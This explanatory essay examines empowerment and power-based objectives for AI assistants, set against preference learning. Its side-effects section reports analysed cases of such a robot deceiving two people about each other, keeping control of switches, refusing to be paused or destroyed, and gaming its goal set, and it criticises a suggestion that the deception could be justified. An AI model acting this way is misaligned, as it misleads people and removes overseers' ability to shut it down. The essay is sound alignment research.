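The kitchen scores 4 by itself because it is better than all three cellars under every preference on the list. One good room therefore scores higher than three bad ones, and adding a second good room still raises the score.

The score depends on how many preferences are on the list. If there is only one, the score ranks menus by their best option. If the list includes every possible ordering, because the person might want anything at all, no room can substitute for another and the score is the number of rooms.

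Kenneth Arrow proposed attaching a probability to each preference and ranking menus by the average value of the person's best option. Foster shows that this method also ranks menus by their number of options if every ordering is equally likely and an option's value is the number of options it matches or beats, including itself. With three rooms and no ties, the best available room is worth 2 on average when one room is open, 2.67 when two are open and 3 when all three are. A designer who counts rooms thus gets the same ranking as one who assumes that people are just as likely to prefer the cellar to the kitchen as the reverse. Foster calls these assumptions unrealistic.

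Anyone who wants a shorter list must decide whose preferences belong on it. Garnett surveys candidates including the person's actual preferences, those they might come to have, those of a reasonable or typical person (which Pattanaik and Xu later proposed), and whatever is objectively valuable. A list based on reasonable people's preferences answers Sen's objection without requiring knowledge of the individual, but somebody has to decide what counts as reasonable. If no preference on the list ever favors a flooded cellar over a kitchen, opening the cellar when the kitchen is already open adds nothing to the score, and a person who needs the cellar to test a pump gets no help. Sugden similarly complained that measures of opportunity are biased against originality.

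### Valuing choice for its own sake

Someone might defend counting options by separating how much freedom people have from how good their options are. Garnett compares this to owning apples, since yours can be better than mine without your having more of them. Sen also distinguishes the extent of a person's freedom from its importance to their well-being. He argues that freedom may be valuable as an end as well as a means, and Foster says that Pattanaik and Xu were mainly concerned with this *intrinsic* value. On such a view, a cellar that nobody would choose may still add to a person's freedom.

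This reply defends counting as a way to measure freedom, but a robot needs something to maximize. If quality also matters, a robot that knows two wings contain equal amounts of freedom still doesn't know which to unlock. People can also value choice for its own sake without valuing every option. According to *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, the standard liberal claim is that choice is intrinsically good at least where a person could rationally prefer more than one of the options to all the others. A choice between a kitchen and a flooded cellar would usually fail that condition, and applying the condition requires a view about which preferences are rational.

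Garnett's defence of counting concerns governments, which he thinks have reasons not to take sides between their citizens' values. Officials may be wrong about what is valuable. People learn from seeing others live differently, and acting on one's own judgment is part of a good life. It may also be illegitimate to coerce people for reasons they can reasonably reject. Much of this carries over to an assistant that many people depend on. These reasons support giving people a wide range of options, including some that officials or designers consider worthless.

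But Garnett's ranking combines the value of particular options, their variety and their number, so more options are not always better. He says that number may be a fairly small part of the ranking. A government that allowed only heterosexual marriage but offered the licence in many fonts would give couples many options with hardly any variety. Variety seems to matter more than number, but people judge variety by their own interests, so Garnett keeps some weight on number as a hedge against that bias. The right balance depends on how strong the reasons for neutrality are, which he thinks only philosophical debate can settle. An assistant built on his view would include the number of options in its objective, but would not maximize that number alone.

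### Equal weights as a fair choice under ignorance

A designer could also admit that equal weights are still a choice of weights, but argue that they are the fair choice for somebody who does not know what people want. This argument has some appeal, because a robot that gives every room the same weight cannot favour its designer's tastes, and it gives the person with the pump as much consideration as the person who wants lunch.

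However, designers are rarely that ignorant. Foster accepts that there is no point objecting that a count leaves out quality if nobody has any information about quality. Usually somebody does, and he thinks defenders of counting must then explain why they ignore it. Designers don't need a detailed theory of human values to know that most people would rather have a kitchen than a flooded cellar. Garnett's reasons might justify discounting such knowledge, but they are ethical reasons, and Garnett does not think they are always decisive.

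Complete ignorance of people's preferences doesn't justify equal weights anyway. If a person might have any preference, Foster's effective freedom ranks one menu above another only when it contains every option in the other and at least one more. Opening B and C is then better than opening B alone, but the rule doesn't rank B against C, or three good rooms against four cellars. Six rooms give 63 possible menus and 1,953 pairs of menus, of which the rule ranks only 602, or 31%. Counting options ranks all the other pairs too, and puts the four cellars above the three good rooms, but someone who knew nothing about people's wishes would have no grounds for those extra rankings.

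A robot still has to act in the remaining cases, and it could either toss a coin or use a little knowledge. Suppose the designer adds only that everyone prefers each of the three good rooms to each of the three cellars, and assumes nothing about how people rank the rooms within either group. Foster's rule then compares 1,368 of the pairs, or 70%. So a designer can avoid the worst results of counting with far less information than a reward function that ranks every outcome would need, and without observing the person who is about to walk in.

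A designer who wants the robot to be fair must also choose whether to treat goals equally or people equally. In the corridor where nine people in ten want the room behind C and the robot can open only one door, treating the goals equally means tossing a coin between B and C, which gets half of the people to their room on average. Giving each person equal weight means opening C. Both policies are impartial, but a designer who calls equal weights on goals fair has to explain why goals deserve equal treatment when that leaves more people outside on average.

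### Which claims about avoiding values survive

Even if the definitions contain value judgments, the assistant could still avoid inferring what a particular person wants. Designers can set every weight before the assistant meets anyone, even if they base the weights on what people usually prefer. Heitzig and Potham's robot forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, although its designers must give it a set of possible goals and a model of how people would pursue them.

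The claim that the approach assumes no weighting of possible goals is harder to defend. Producing the same ranking as an equal weighting doesn't require believing in one, but a defender still needs a reason to think that more bits are good for people. If the reason is that people with more bits more often get what they want, whether that is true depends on what they want, so the defender has to assume some weighting of goals. The theorem that links effective empowerment to average reward assumes a uniform one. If the reason is that choice is good in itself, no weighting is necessary, but then a gain in bits is no evidence that the robot has helped anybody reach a goal.

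The objective does involve an ethical choice, and the philosopher Ian Carter, a leading defender of neutral measurement whose work Garnett discusses, does not claim otherwise. Carter measures freedom by the physical changes a person can make to their surroundings. He distinguishes between a *value-independent* measure, which people could adopt without ethical reasons, and a *value-neutral* one, which does not imply that any competing ethical view is better than the others. He claims only neutrality for his measure, and he justifies it by appeal to autonomy and progress. Sugden objects that physics is one perspective among many, and that a biologist or an artist would measure the same changes differently. Garnett answers that our reasons for valuing opportunity can help us choose between such perspectives, so the argument is about which measure is best. An assistant's objective could also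 be neutral between kitchens and cellars, but its designers would have to defend that neutrality to people who think a flooded cellar should count for less.

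## The case for stating the ethical choices openly

If an assistant's objective cannot be free of ethical choices, its designers can at least write those choices down. Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed an objective of this kind in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and in August 2026 they rebuilt it from explicit axioms. Their robot tries to ensure that people's ability to attain a wide range of goals stays high and fairly distributed over the long run. Six numbers in the formulas, which Heitzig and Potham call normative parameters, determine, for example, how much an unreliable option is worth.

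### From goals to bits

In this approach, a goal is a set of states in which the person counts as having got what they wanted, such as all the states in which they are in room C. In the 2026 paper, every state must belong to at least one of the possible goals the designer lists, a condition Heitzig and Potham call coverage.

In their suggested model of human behavior, a person pursuing a given goal sometimes acts from habit and otherwise chooses actions according to the Boltzmann formula, and social norms shape what people expect of one another.

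From the goals and the human model, the robot calculates the person's *capability* for each goal *g* in state *s*:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not in } g \text{ and nothing further can happen}\\ \gamma_h\,\mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s′ is the next state and γ_h is a discount factor. Capability is the chance that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it, multiplied by γ_h for each step it takes. If somebody has an 80% chance of reaching a room in three steps and γ_h is 0.9, their capability for that room is 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 0.58. The 80% has to come from the human model, so it allows for the person's mistakes.

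A person's power combines their capabilities for all the goals:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If ζ (zeta) is 2 and there is no discounting, someone who can reach either of two rooms for certain has a sum of 1² + 1² = 2 and a power of 1 bit. If they have only an even chance of reaching whichever room they try for, the sum is (½)² + (½)² = ½ and their power is −1 bit. With a single certain room, their power would be 0 bits, so this measure ranks one certain room above two even chances.

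Coverage actually rules out negative power. The person is always in some state, that state belongs to some goal, and an attained goal adds 1 to the sum. The figure of −1 comes from counting only the rooms as goals, and it changes if being in the corridor is a goal too:

| What the person can do | Only the rooms are goals | The corridor is also a goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| reach either room for certain | 1 bit | 1.58 bits |
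| reach either room with an even chance | −1 bit | 0.58 bits |
| reach neither room | minus infinity | 0 bits |

For one person at one moment, the extra goal never changes which situation scores higher, but it shrinks the gaps between scores, which affects how the robot weighs this person against others. The 2025 version allowed negative power. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) allows it again, because it drops coverage and assumes that nobody has attained a goal before anyone acts.

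### Which parts the axioms force

Heitzig and Potham derive most of the power formula from conditions they think a measure of power should meet. The measure must be neutral between goals and rise continuously with each capability. A goal that is equally attainable in two situations must not affect which situation ranks higher, and adding an unattainable goal must change nothing. Together, these conditions imply that power depends on a sum with one term for each goal.

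The shape of the terms follows from a condition about delay. A delay that multiplies all of someone's capabilities by the same factor must not reverse the ranking of two situations. Only a power of the capability, C^ζ, meets this condition and still gives zero for an unattainable goal. The logarithm follows from requiring power to add up across independent situations. Someone who can choose between two rooms and, separately, among four meals has eight combinations, and log₂ 8 = 3 is the sum of 1 bit and 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham called their use of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary" in the 2025 version, but it is now based on an axiom that a critic can accept or reject.

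The value judgment is easiest to see in the condition called reliability preference. Under this condition, a person gains power when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, which requires ζ to be above 1. Suppose a robot has time either to make one door work every time or to make three doors each work half the time. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 for the single door and ¾ for the three, so the robot repairs the single door. But a person equally likely to want any of the three rooms would get in a third of the time with the single door and half the time with the three. If ζ were below log₂ 3, about 1.58, the robot would repair all three, and the axioms permit that too. One can defend the preference for reliability because people plan more easily around a door that always works, but this is an argument about what is good for people.

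Heitzig and Potham choose ζ = 2 mainly for symmetry. They think complete control and complete subjection to chance should lie equally far from zero. A person with full control over which of *k* goals comes about has log₂ *k* bits of power. If each goal instead comes about with probability 1/*k* whatever the person does, their power is (1 − ζ) log₂ *k*, which is the negative of log₂ *k* only when ζ = 2. This symmetry is tidy, but it is a weak reason for choosing a number that determines which doors people can use, and it depends on negative values that coverage rules out.

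Heitzig and Potham are more candid about how they define capability. Six other axioms leave a family of possible formulas, and plain averaging over the next state is only one of them. They choose the simplest, saying it seems "more honest to make a pragmatic choice" than to invent further axioms. A designer could instead take the square root of the average squared capability, which also satisfies the six axioms. An even chance would then count as 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the two unreliable rooms would give 0 bits instead of −1.

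### How power compares with channel capacity

Heitzig and Potham object to channel capacity because it has no clear connection to attaining goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the two conflict. A person has four possible goals and three moves. The robot can let the person move to any of the goals, or it can block the goals and let the person flip seven switches that have nothing to do with them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues measure capacity over the whole sequence of states, so the timing of a move also counts. The switches give a capacity of 9 bits, compared with 3.70 bits for the goals. A robot that maximizes capacity therefore chooses the switches and blocks every goal.

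In simple cases the measures are close relatives. Suppose that the person acts once, that each outcome is a separate goal, that ζ = 1, and that the person always takes the action most likely to attain their goal. Heitzig and Potham prove that power is then at least as large as capacity. For the two doors whose rooms a fault swaps one time in ten, power is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, against a capacity of 0.53. For any ζ of 1 or more, they prove that power is at least

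$$\max_{p(a)}\big[\,I(A;S')-(\zeta-1)\,H(S'\mid A)\,\big]$$

where H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, that remains once the action is known. This is capacity with a penalty for chance. With ζ = 2 the faulty doors score only 0.06 bits on it, while the person's power is 0.70. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold when people act over many steps.

The inequality fails once people make mistakes. Suppose somebody repairs the fault, which raises the capacity to one bit, but the person picks the door they want only 60% of the time. With ζ = 1, their power is log₂ 1.2, or 0.26 bits. Unlike capacity, power falls when people make mistakes, so Heitzig and Potham expect their robot to limit the number of options it offers and sometimes ask for confirmation.

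### The normative parameters

Two of the six numbers are part of the measure of individual power. The other four determine how the robot combines power across people, time and uncertain futures.

| Parameter | Effect of a larger value | Value in the 2025 simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| γ_h, between 0 and 1 | goals that take longer to attain count for more | 0.99 |
| ζ, above 1 | reliable options count for more than uncertain ones | 2 |
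| ξ, above 0 | the least powerful people get more protection | 1 |
| γ_r, between 0 and 1 | people's power in the far future counts for more | 0.99 |
| η, above 0 | the robot prefers power to stay steady over time | 1.1 |
| ρ, above 0 | the robot tries harder to reduce uncertainty about people's power | 1 (implied by the equations) |

A seventh number sets how strictly the robot maximizes the result.

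In the 2025 simulation, one person stood behind a locked door in a small grid. The designers made every open square a possible goal and did not tell the robot which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. These runs are evidence that a robot can learn to pursue this objective in a toy world, but not that the parameters are well chosen, since all five runs used the same ones.

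Some choices missing from the list, such as whether to count similar rooms as one goal, can matter more than any on it. The robot in the earlier example can unlock either a kitchen and a library or three flooded cellars. If each room and the corridor are separate goals, the cellars give 2 bits and the kitchen and library give 1.58, so the robot unlocks the cellars. If the designer instead enters "being in a cellar" as one goal, the cellars give 1 bit and the robot unlocks the kitchen and library. Both sets of goals satisfy coverage. No setting of the six numbers reverses either result, because the person can reach every unlocked room with certainty and in the same number of steps.

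Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure can be distorted or manipulated if the set contains many variations of one goal, or if some goals are much broader than others. One remedy they suggest is to make every state in the robot's model a goal, so that nobody has to choose. But then the number of cellars depends on how finely the model divides up the basement. The same rule would also remove the measure's advantage over channel capacity in the switches example. With three moves a person can produce 64 arrangements of seven switches, which amounts to 6 bits if each arrangement is a goal. The robot that freezes the switches leaves only five states within reach, or 2.32 bits. So the capability measure favours the useful interface only if somebody has left the switch settings off the list of goals.

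The list of normative parameters also omits the human model, although the model contains choices about how the robot ought to behave. In the 2025 version, the robot assumes that people expect the worst from it unless it has committed to something better. Heitzig and Potham say they made this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. Correcting the human model to match real behaviour would therefore also change what the robot is inclined to do.

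### Side effects

Heitzig and Potham name several consequences that might be undesirable, including that the robot may give people false beliefs about each other. In their example, two people must each decide whether to cooperate. If both do, each has a ¾ chance of reaching their goal, and if neither does, each has a ⅙ chance. If only one cooperates, that person has a ⅓ chance and the other is certain to succeed. Cooperating therefore makes sense only if you expect the other person not to.

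When both people have correct expectations, one cooperates and the other takes advantage. If the robot makes each falsely believe that the other will not cooperate, both cooperate. The worse-off person's chance rises from ⅓ to ¾, and the average rises from ⅔ to ¾, so the robot prefers to deceive them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better result might justify the deception. They also suggest a penalty for differences between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts. Somebody would have to set the size of that penalty, and so decide how much human power is worth giving up to keep the robot honest.

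The robot may also become more powerful than the person it is helping. Heitzig and Potham describe a row of boxes, each containing some switches with labels the person can read and more with labels only the robot can read. The robot hands over the switches with labels the person can read and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person cannot use would delay it in opening the next box. It does not flip the switches it keeps, since it does not know how the person would want them set, unless flipping them is the only way to open the next box.

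Heitzig and Potham add that the robot might sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, and that it might shift power between people or between periods. They say it is unclear whether any of these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power as the formulas measure it. This defence relies on the measure to excuse the measure's own side effects, even though Heitzig and Potham also say the measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power. Someone the robot has deceived about a colleague could reasonably say they have lost control over their own decision, whatever happened to their chances of success.

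Heitzig and Potham call for thorough, independent red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately look for ways to make the whole system fail. Among other failures, they want people to look for wishful thinking in the models the robot relies on. Suppose two doors work perfectly, and a new model of the person raises the estimated chance that they pick the right one from 60% to 90%. With ζ = 2, measured power rises from −0.47 to 0.70 bits, although nothing has changed for the person. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues write that a robot maximizing this kind of measure can also game the choice of goals, and they do not claim that the measure is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig co-wrote their paper, so it is not the outside scrutiny that he and Potham asked for.

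### Learning how to weight the goals

Heitzig and Potham also describe a middle course between their approach and assistance games. The robot would begin with no idea of people's goals, form beliefs by watching what people do, and weight each goal by its current probability *w*:

$$\sum_{g} w(g)\,C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

If the robot never learns, the weights stay equal and it ranks situations exactly as before, but if it learns quickly, it soon puts most of the weight on what this person seems to want. The formula changes little because, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, one can already read the unweighted sum as assuming a uniform prior over goals.

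Suppose the robot can either make door C work every time and leave B shut, or make both doors work 80% of the time. With ζ = 2, the first option scores w(C) and the second scores 0.64. At equal weights of one half, the robot repairs both doors. If the person then takes one step towards C, the Boltzmann model with β = 2 raises w(C) to 0.88, and the robot repairs only C. But if a person who wanted C stepped left twice to get round a wet patch, the model would raise w(B) to 0.98. Given the same choice with the doors swapped, the robot would then repair B and leave C shut. Learning makes the robot more useful to people whose behaviour it understands, but it also brings back the error that goal-agnostic assistance avoids.

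Slower learning reduces the risk but makes the robot less helpful to some people. Suppose the robot averages the learned weights with equal weights, giving the learned ones a quarter of the total. Two steps to the left then raise w(B) to only 0.62, so the robot repairs both doors. It does the same for someone who walks straight towards C, who then gets through 80% of the time when they could have got through every time. The speed of learning is therefore another normative parameter.

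Even with fast learning, the result is not quite an assistance game. A robot in an assistance game maximizes expected reward, which for goals of this kind means ζ = 1. With equal weights, it would choose to have both doors work 60% of the time over having only C work, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. With ζ = 2, the values are 0.36 and 0.5, so the robot repairs only C. The difference disappears only when the robot is sure of the goal. Unequal weights also violate neutrality, so adopting the proposal means giving up one of the axioms from which Heitzig and Potham derived the formula.

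Some of Heitzig and Potham's conclusions may not depend much on how goals are weighted. In one model of dividing money between two people, they found that an equal split was best whether all goals counted equally, more specific goals counted for less, or more specific goals counted for much more.

### Does openness settle the dispute?

Heitzig and Potham list normative parameters, which means giving up the most ambitious claim made for empowerment, that the objective contains no ethical choice. They can still make the most modest claim, that the objective doesn't require inferring the individual's goal, unless somebody adds the learned weights. Their working hypothesis is that a completely goal-agnostic approach is enough to make AI systems both safe and useful.

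Stating the ethical choices openly makes them easier to criticize. A critic who dislikes the robot's preference for one reliable door can identify the axiom responsible and work out how changing ζ would affect it. Deciding to count states also involves an ethical judgment, but that judgment is much harder to dispute when nobody noticed making it.

But designers can be just as open about value learning. They can publish the goal prior and the rationality parameter of an assistance game, and Armstrong and Mindermann hoped for something similar, a small set of normative assumptions. So openness is not a reason to increase people's power rather than learn what they want. Openness also doesn't produce agreement. Two people can understand what ζ does and still want to set it to different values, and the axioms don't determine whose value the robot should use.

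The remaining dispute is over how much designers must specify under each approach, and how much harm follows if they get it wrong. Six numbers are far easier to write down and debate than a reward function that ranks every outcome. But the set of goals and the human model are much larger, and in the cellar example, changing the set of goals reverses what the robot does. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the goals from what large language models have learned about people in general. Nobody would then need data on a particular person's goals, but the robot would depend on the models' representation of what people tend to want.

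## Whether to count what a person could do or what the person does

Every measure of a person's control needs a human model to specify what the person can do. Channel capacity needs only a minimal one. In one test by Du and colleagues, blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid, and the assistant assumed only that the person could step into any adjacent free space. It had no information about their goal or policy. The action frequencies used to calculate channel capacity are hypothetical. Du and colleagues call them a *probing* distribution and point out that they never generate anyone's behaviour.

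Such a thin model counts actions that people would never find, such as the keystrokes in Cannell's cryptocurrency example. Suppose only one of 10,000 possible codes opens a door, and a person gets one try at the keypad. They can end up in the room or stay in the corridor, so their capacity is 1 bit whether or not they know the code. A robot that maximizes capacity therefore has no reason to tell them the code. If they type a code at random, the mutual information between the code they type and where they end up is about 0.0015 bits, which describes their control much better.

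### Measuring actual behaviour

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* replaces capacity with effective empowerment, the mutual information for the way the person really acts. Its objective adds this up over time:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here π_H is the person's policy, π_R is the robot's, a^H_t is what the person does at time t, and s⁺ is the state at a randomly chosen later moment, with nearer moments more likely. The reason for the change is partly practical, since a robot can record what people do but not what a more capable person would have done.

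Suppose four doors are open, each leads to a different room, and the person goes through one of them. The capacity is 2 bits. Someone who takes door C 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time has an effective empowerment of

$$0.97\log_2\frac{1}{0.97}+3\times 0.01\log_2\frac{1}{0.01}\approx 0.24 \text{ bits}$$

Someone who always takes C has 0 bits.

The method for estimating this quantity is called Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. It trains neural networks to produce three representations, which are lists of numbers:

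- φ(s, a^R, a^H) represents the current state together with the robot's action and the person's action.
- φ′(s, a^R) represents the same moment but leaves out the person's action.
- ψ(g) represents a later state g.

The training is a matching exercise. The networks receive a batch of recorded moments and a batch of later states, and they learn to give a high score (the inner product of two representations) to each moment paired with the state that really followed it, and a low score to the mismatched pairs. If training succeeds, the scores settle at

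$$\phi^{\top}\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{C_1\,P(g)},\qquad \phi'^{\top}\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R)}{C_2\,P(g)}$$

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting one from the other cancels P(g), which would be hard to estimate, and leaves the robot's reward:

$$r=(\phi-\phi')^{\top}\psi(g)=\log\frac{P(g\mid s,a^R,a^H)}{P(g\mid s,a^R)}+\log\frac{C_2}{C_1}$$

The first term is large when the person's action made the outcome much more likely than it would otherwise have seemed. Its average is the mutual information. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the robot to maximize this reward.

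With the four doors, and ignoring the constants, the robot gets 0.04 bits each time the person takes C and 6.64 bits on the rare occasions when they take another door. It gets 0.24 bits on average.

The constants do no harm if they really are constant, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use nearly the same estimator but allow the leftover terms to depend on the situation and the action. They note that these terms vanish only as the number of mismatched pairs grows without limit. A leftover term that varied between situations could lead a robot to seek places where the estimate is merely too high. In the small games where Song and colleagues could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates and the calculated values had rank correlations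 of 0.80 to 0.94.

### The average and the largest surprise

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also explains effective empowerment geometrically. Each action leads to a distribution over later states, and these distributions mark out a shape. The average distribution, weighted by how often the person takes each action, is a point inside this shape. Remark 3.1 equates the mutual information with the distance from this point to the farthest distribution that any action produces. Distance here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. More control then corresponds to a larger shape.

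The remark fails for the person who favours C. The divergence for C is log₂(1/0.97), or 0.04 bits, and for each of the other doors it is log₂(1/0.01), or 6.64 bits. The largest divergence is 6.64 bits, but the mutual information, which is the *average* divergence, is 0.24 bits. If the person takes each of the other doors only once in a thousand times, the largest divergence rises to 9.97 bits while the mutual information falls to 0.03 bits.

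The equation does hold when the person takes each door a quarter of the time, because all four divergences and the mutual information are then 2 bits. In general, it holds for the frequencies that achieve the capacity. The mistake does not affect ESR, which estimates the average. But the growing shape represents what a person could do, and effective empowerment, which depends on what the person does, can be close to zero however large the shape is.

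### Is there a human model in it?

The introduction to *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* claims that the objective works "without assuming a human model", yet its algorithm lists the human policy as an input. The two are consistent only on a narrow reading of the claim. ESR needs samples of the behaviour that the policy produces, not a formula for the policy, so nobody has to assume in advance that people are Boltzmann-rational, although the theorem that connects the objective to reward does assume it.

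The trained networks model what tends to follow when this person acts, which depends on what the person usually does next. They can therefore be wrong about anyone who behaves differently. The robot also has to observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them. In the published experiments, the person was always simulated. For the cooking game Overcooked, for example, a program that had learned to imitate people played the human, and the paper acknowledges that real people may act differently. ESR avoids modelling a reward function or using a hand-written theory of human choice, but it still relies on a model of the person's behaviour.

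### Someone who knows what they want

A settled person's low score matters because the robot acts to raise it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each bit adds 1 to the robot's score, each door it opens subtracts 0.2, and trying a shut door leaves the person in the corridor. For someone equally likely to try any door, the robot does best by opening three, which scores 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. For someone who tries C 97% of the time, opening C scores 0.19 − 0.2, which is just below zero, and opening any other door or set of doors scores worse, so the robot opens nothing. It also opens nothing for someone who always tries C, since no door adds any bits. A robot that maximized capacity would open three doors for each of these people, so the one who always tries C would have a three in four chance of getting in.

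The result can be worse if people respond to what the robot does. Suppose all four doors are open and the person always takes C, but picks one of the others at random when they see that C is shut. Shutting C raises their effective empowerment from 0 to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, so a robot maximizing effective empowerment shuts the only door they want. ESR could learn this tactic from how the person reacts. A robot that maximizes capacity would leave C open, because shutting it lowers the capacity from 2 bits to 1.58.

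A defender could reply that the robot does not know which goal a person has, so it should consider everyone it might be helping. Suppose it learns from 100 people, each completely settled on one of four rooms, with 25 people per room. If it cannot tell them apart, it will treat them as one person who picks a room at random and has 2 bits of effective empowerment, so it has good reason to open doors. The theorem permits this reading because it allows the distribution of rewards to represent a population. But whether a settled person gets help now depends on whose records the designer pools. If the robot later learns to recognize individuals, it will predict each of them perfectly and calculate that their effective empowerment has dropped to zero, although nobody has lost any control.

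Pooling doesn't make the robot favour the rooms people want, either. In the earlier corridor, nine people in ten want C and the robot can open only one door. Suppose the tenth person tries B. Opening C gets nine people into a room and leaves one in the corridor, while opening B gets one into a room and leaves nine in the corridor. Both splits give 0.47 bits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* describes its objective as helping people "reach the desired states, not all states", but here the objective gives the robot no reason to prefer the popular room, even with accurate records of what people do.

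Effective empowerment usefully reflects an agent's skill, which capacity does not. Song and colleagues measured it for AI agents built on language models, in a grid with movable boxes and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods. As the researchers added boxes or disks, the agents' effective empowerment fell further below the theoretical maximum, and their average rewards fell too. But the measure tracked skill because the researchers had given the agents a variety of randomly chosen goals. An agent that always pursued the same goal from the same position, and never made a mistake, would have scored close to zero.

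### Doing the predictable part

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) make better use of the low empowerment score that a predictable person gets. Their assistant completes computer code. A programmer typing boilerplate, routine code that anybody would write in much the same way, is easy to predict and so has little empowerment at that moment. The assistant should write the boilerplate and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

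To train it, Ellis and colleagues take a program that a person wrote, cut it at a random point, and use a language model to estimate the probability of the text that follows. The assistant learns to produce the longest continuation that stays under a threshold of surprise, η:

$$i^*=\max\big\{\,i : -\log_2\hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i}\mid \ell_{1:n})<\eta\,\big\}$$

Each ℓ is a token (a word or part of a word), n is the point of the cut, and π̂ is the language model's estimate. If η = 1, for example, the continuation must have a total probability above one half. The assistant could then write 22 tokens that were each 97% predictable, but it would stop before a choice among four equally likely tokens. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to one that made more suggestions, and they accepted its suggestions 31% more often.

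A settled person gets help from this design because the assistant does the obvious thing for them. Ellis and colleagues say that it does not try to infer the person's goal. It does predict what the person will write, though, and for people with different goals an accurate prediction has to satisfy

$$\hat\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_{g}P(g\mid h)\,\pi(a\mid g,h)$$

where h is everything the person has done so far and g is a goal. The weights P(g | h) are what goal inference calculates. A language model need not store a list of goals to match this sum, but when it completes a function correctly from the function's name, it has in effect worked out what the function is for.

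The earlier errors can therefore recur. In the wet floor example, a person who wants the room on the right steps left twice. A predictor that uses the Boltzmann model with β = 2 then raises the probability of another step left from 50% to 87%. An assistant that acted on this prediction would carry the person the wrong way. In a code editor, such an error does little harm because the programmer can reject the suggestion.

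### When people make mistakes

The example so far leaves open why the person sometimes takes a door other than C. If they always want C and take the other doors by mistake, capacity, effective empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's goal-based measure of power each treat those mistakes differently. The table gives all three measures in bits. The last column uses ζ = 2, counts only the rooms as goals, and assumes that the person would be equally accurate whichever room they wanted.

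| How someone who wants C behaves | Capacity | Effective empowerment | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| always takes C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| takes C 97% of the time and each other door 1% | 2 | 0.24 | 1.91 |
| takes any door at random | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Effective empowerment counts mistakes as control, so a person who acts at random gets the highest possible score. Mistakes do not affect capacity. Of these three measures, only power falls as the person gets worse at reaching what they want.

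Counting what a person does, rather than what they could do, makes a robot more careful about the person's mistakes. In an example from Heitzig and Potham, a person orders a robot to do A or B and gives the wrong order 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.89, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. If the robot first asks them to confirm, and starts again when they don't, the capability rises to 0.96. Asking for a second confirmation lowers it slightly because of the delay. A robot that maximized what the person could do would have no reason to ask.

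The same reasoning limits how many options the robot offers. Suppose the person chooses from a menu of k options, one of which they want, and follows the Boltzmann formula with values of 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. They pick the right one with probability

$$p_k=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

and their power is log₂(k p_k^ζ). A longer menu contains more goals but makes each one harder to reach. Setting the derivative to zero gives Heitzig and Potham's result for the best size:

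$$k^*\approx\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With ζ = 2, this is about 2 options for someone with β = 1 and 19 for someone with β = 3. A robot that maximized capacity would keep adding options in both cases.

Nineteen options is a surprisingly long menu, since a person with β = 3 would pick what they wanted from it only 53% of the time. With 10 options they would be right 69% of the time and have 2.25 bits of power, compared with 2.40 for the longer menu. The robot gives up 16 percentage points of accuracy to gain 0.15 bits. It does so because, under the formula, the person's chance of success at the menu size that maximizes power is roughly 1 − 1/ζ unless β is small. Heitzig and Potham present the result as a way to avoid overwhelming people, but with ζ = 2 their robot stops adding options only when people choose the wrong one almost half the time.

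### What one can measure and what one has to choose

In the formula for menu size, β describes how accurately people choose, and Heitzig and Potham suggest estimating it from observations. ζ expresses how much reliability matters compared with variety, which cannot be determined by observing behaviour. For someone with β = 3, the best menu has 38 options if ζ is 1.5, and the person succeeds 35% of the time. If ζ is 3, the best menu has 10 options and the person succeeds 69% of the time. By choosing ζ, a designer is deciding how often it is acceptable for people to end up with something they did not want.

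An error in β matters too. If the robot assumes β = 3 for someone whose β is really 1, it will offer 19 options, and the person will pick the right one 13% of the time, compared with 73% if it had offered the two options that suit them. The opposite error gives a careful person only two options when they could have handled many more.

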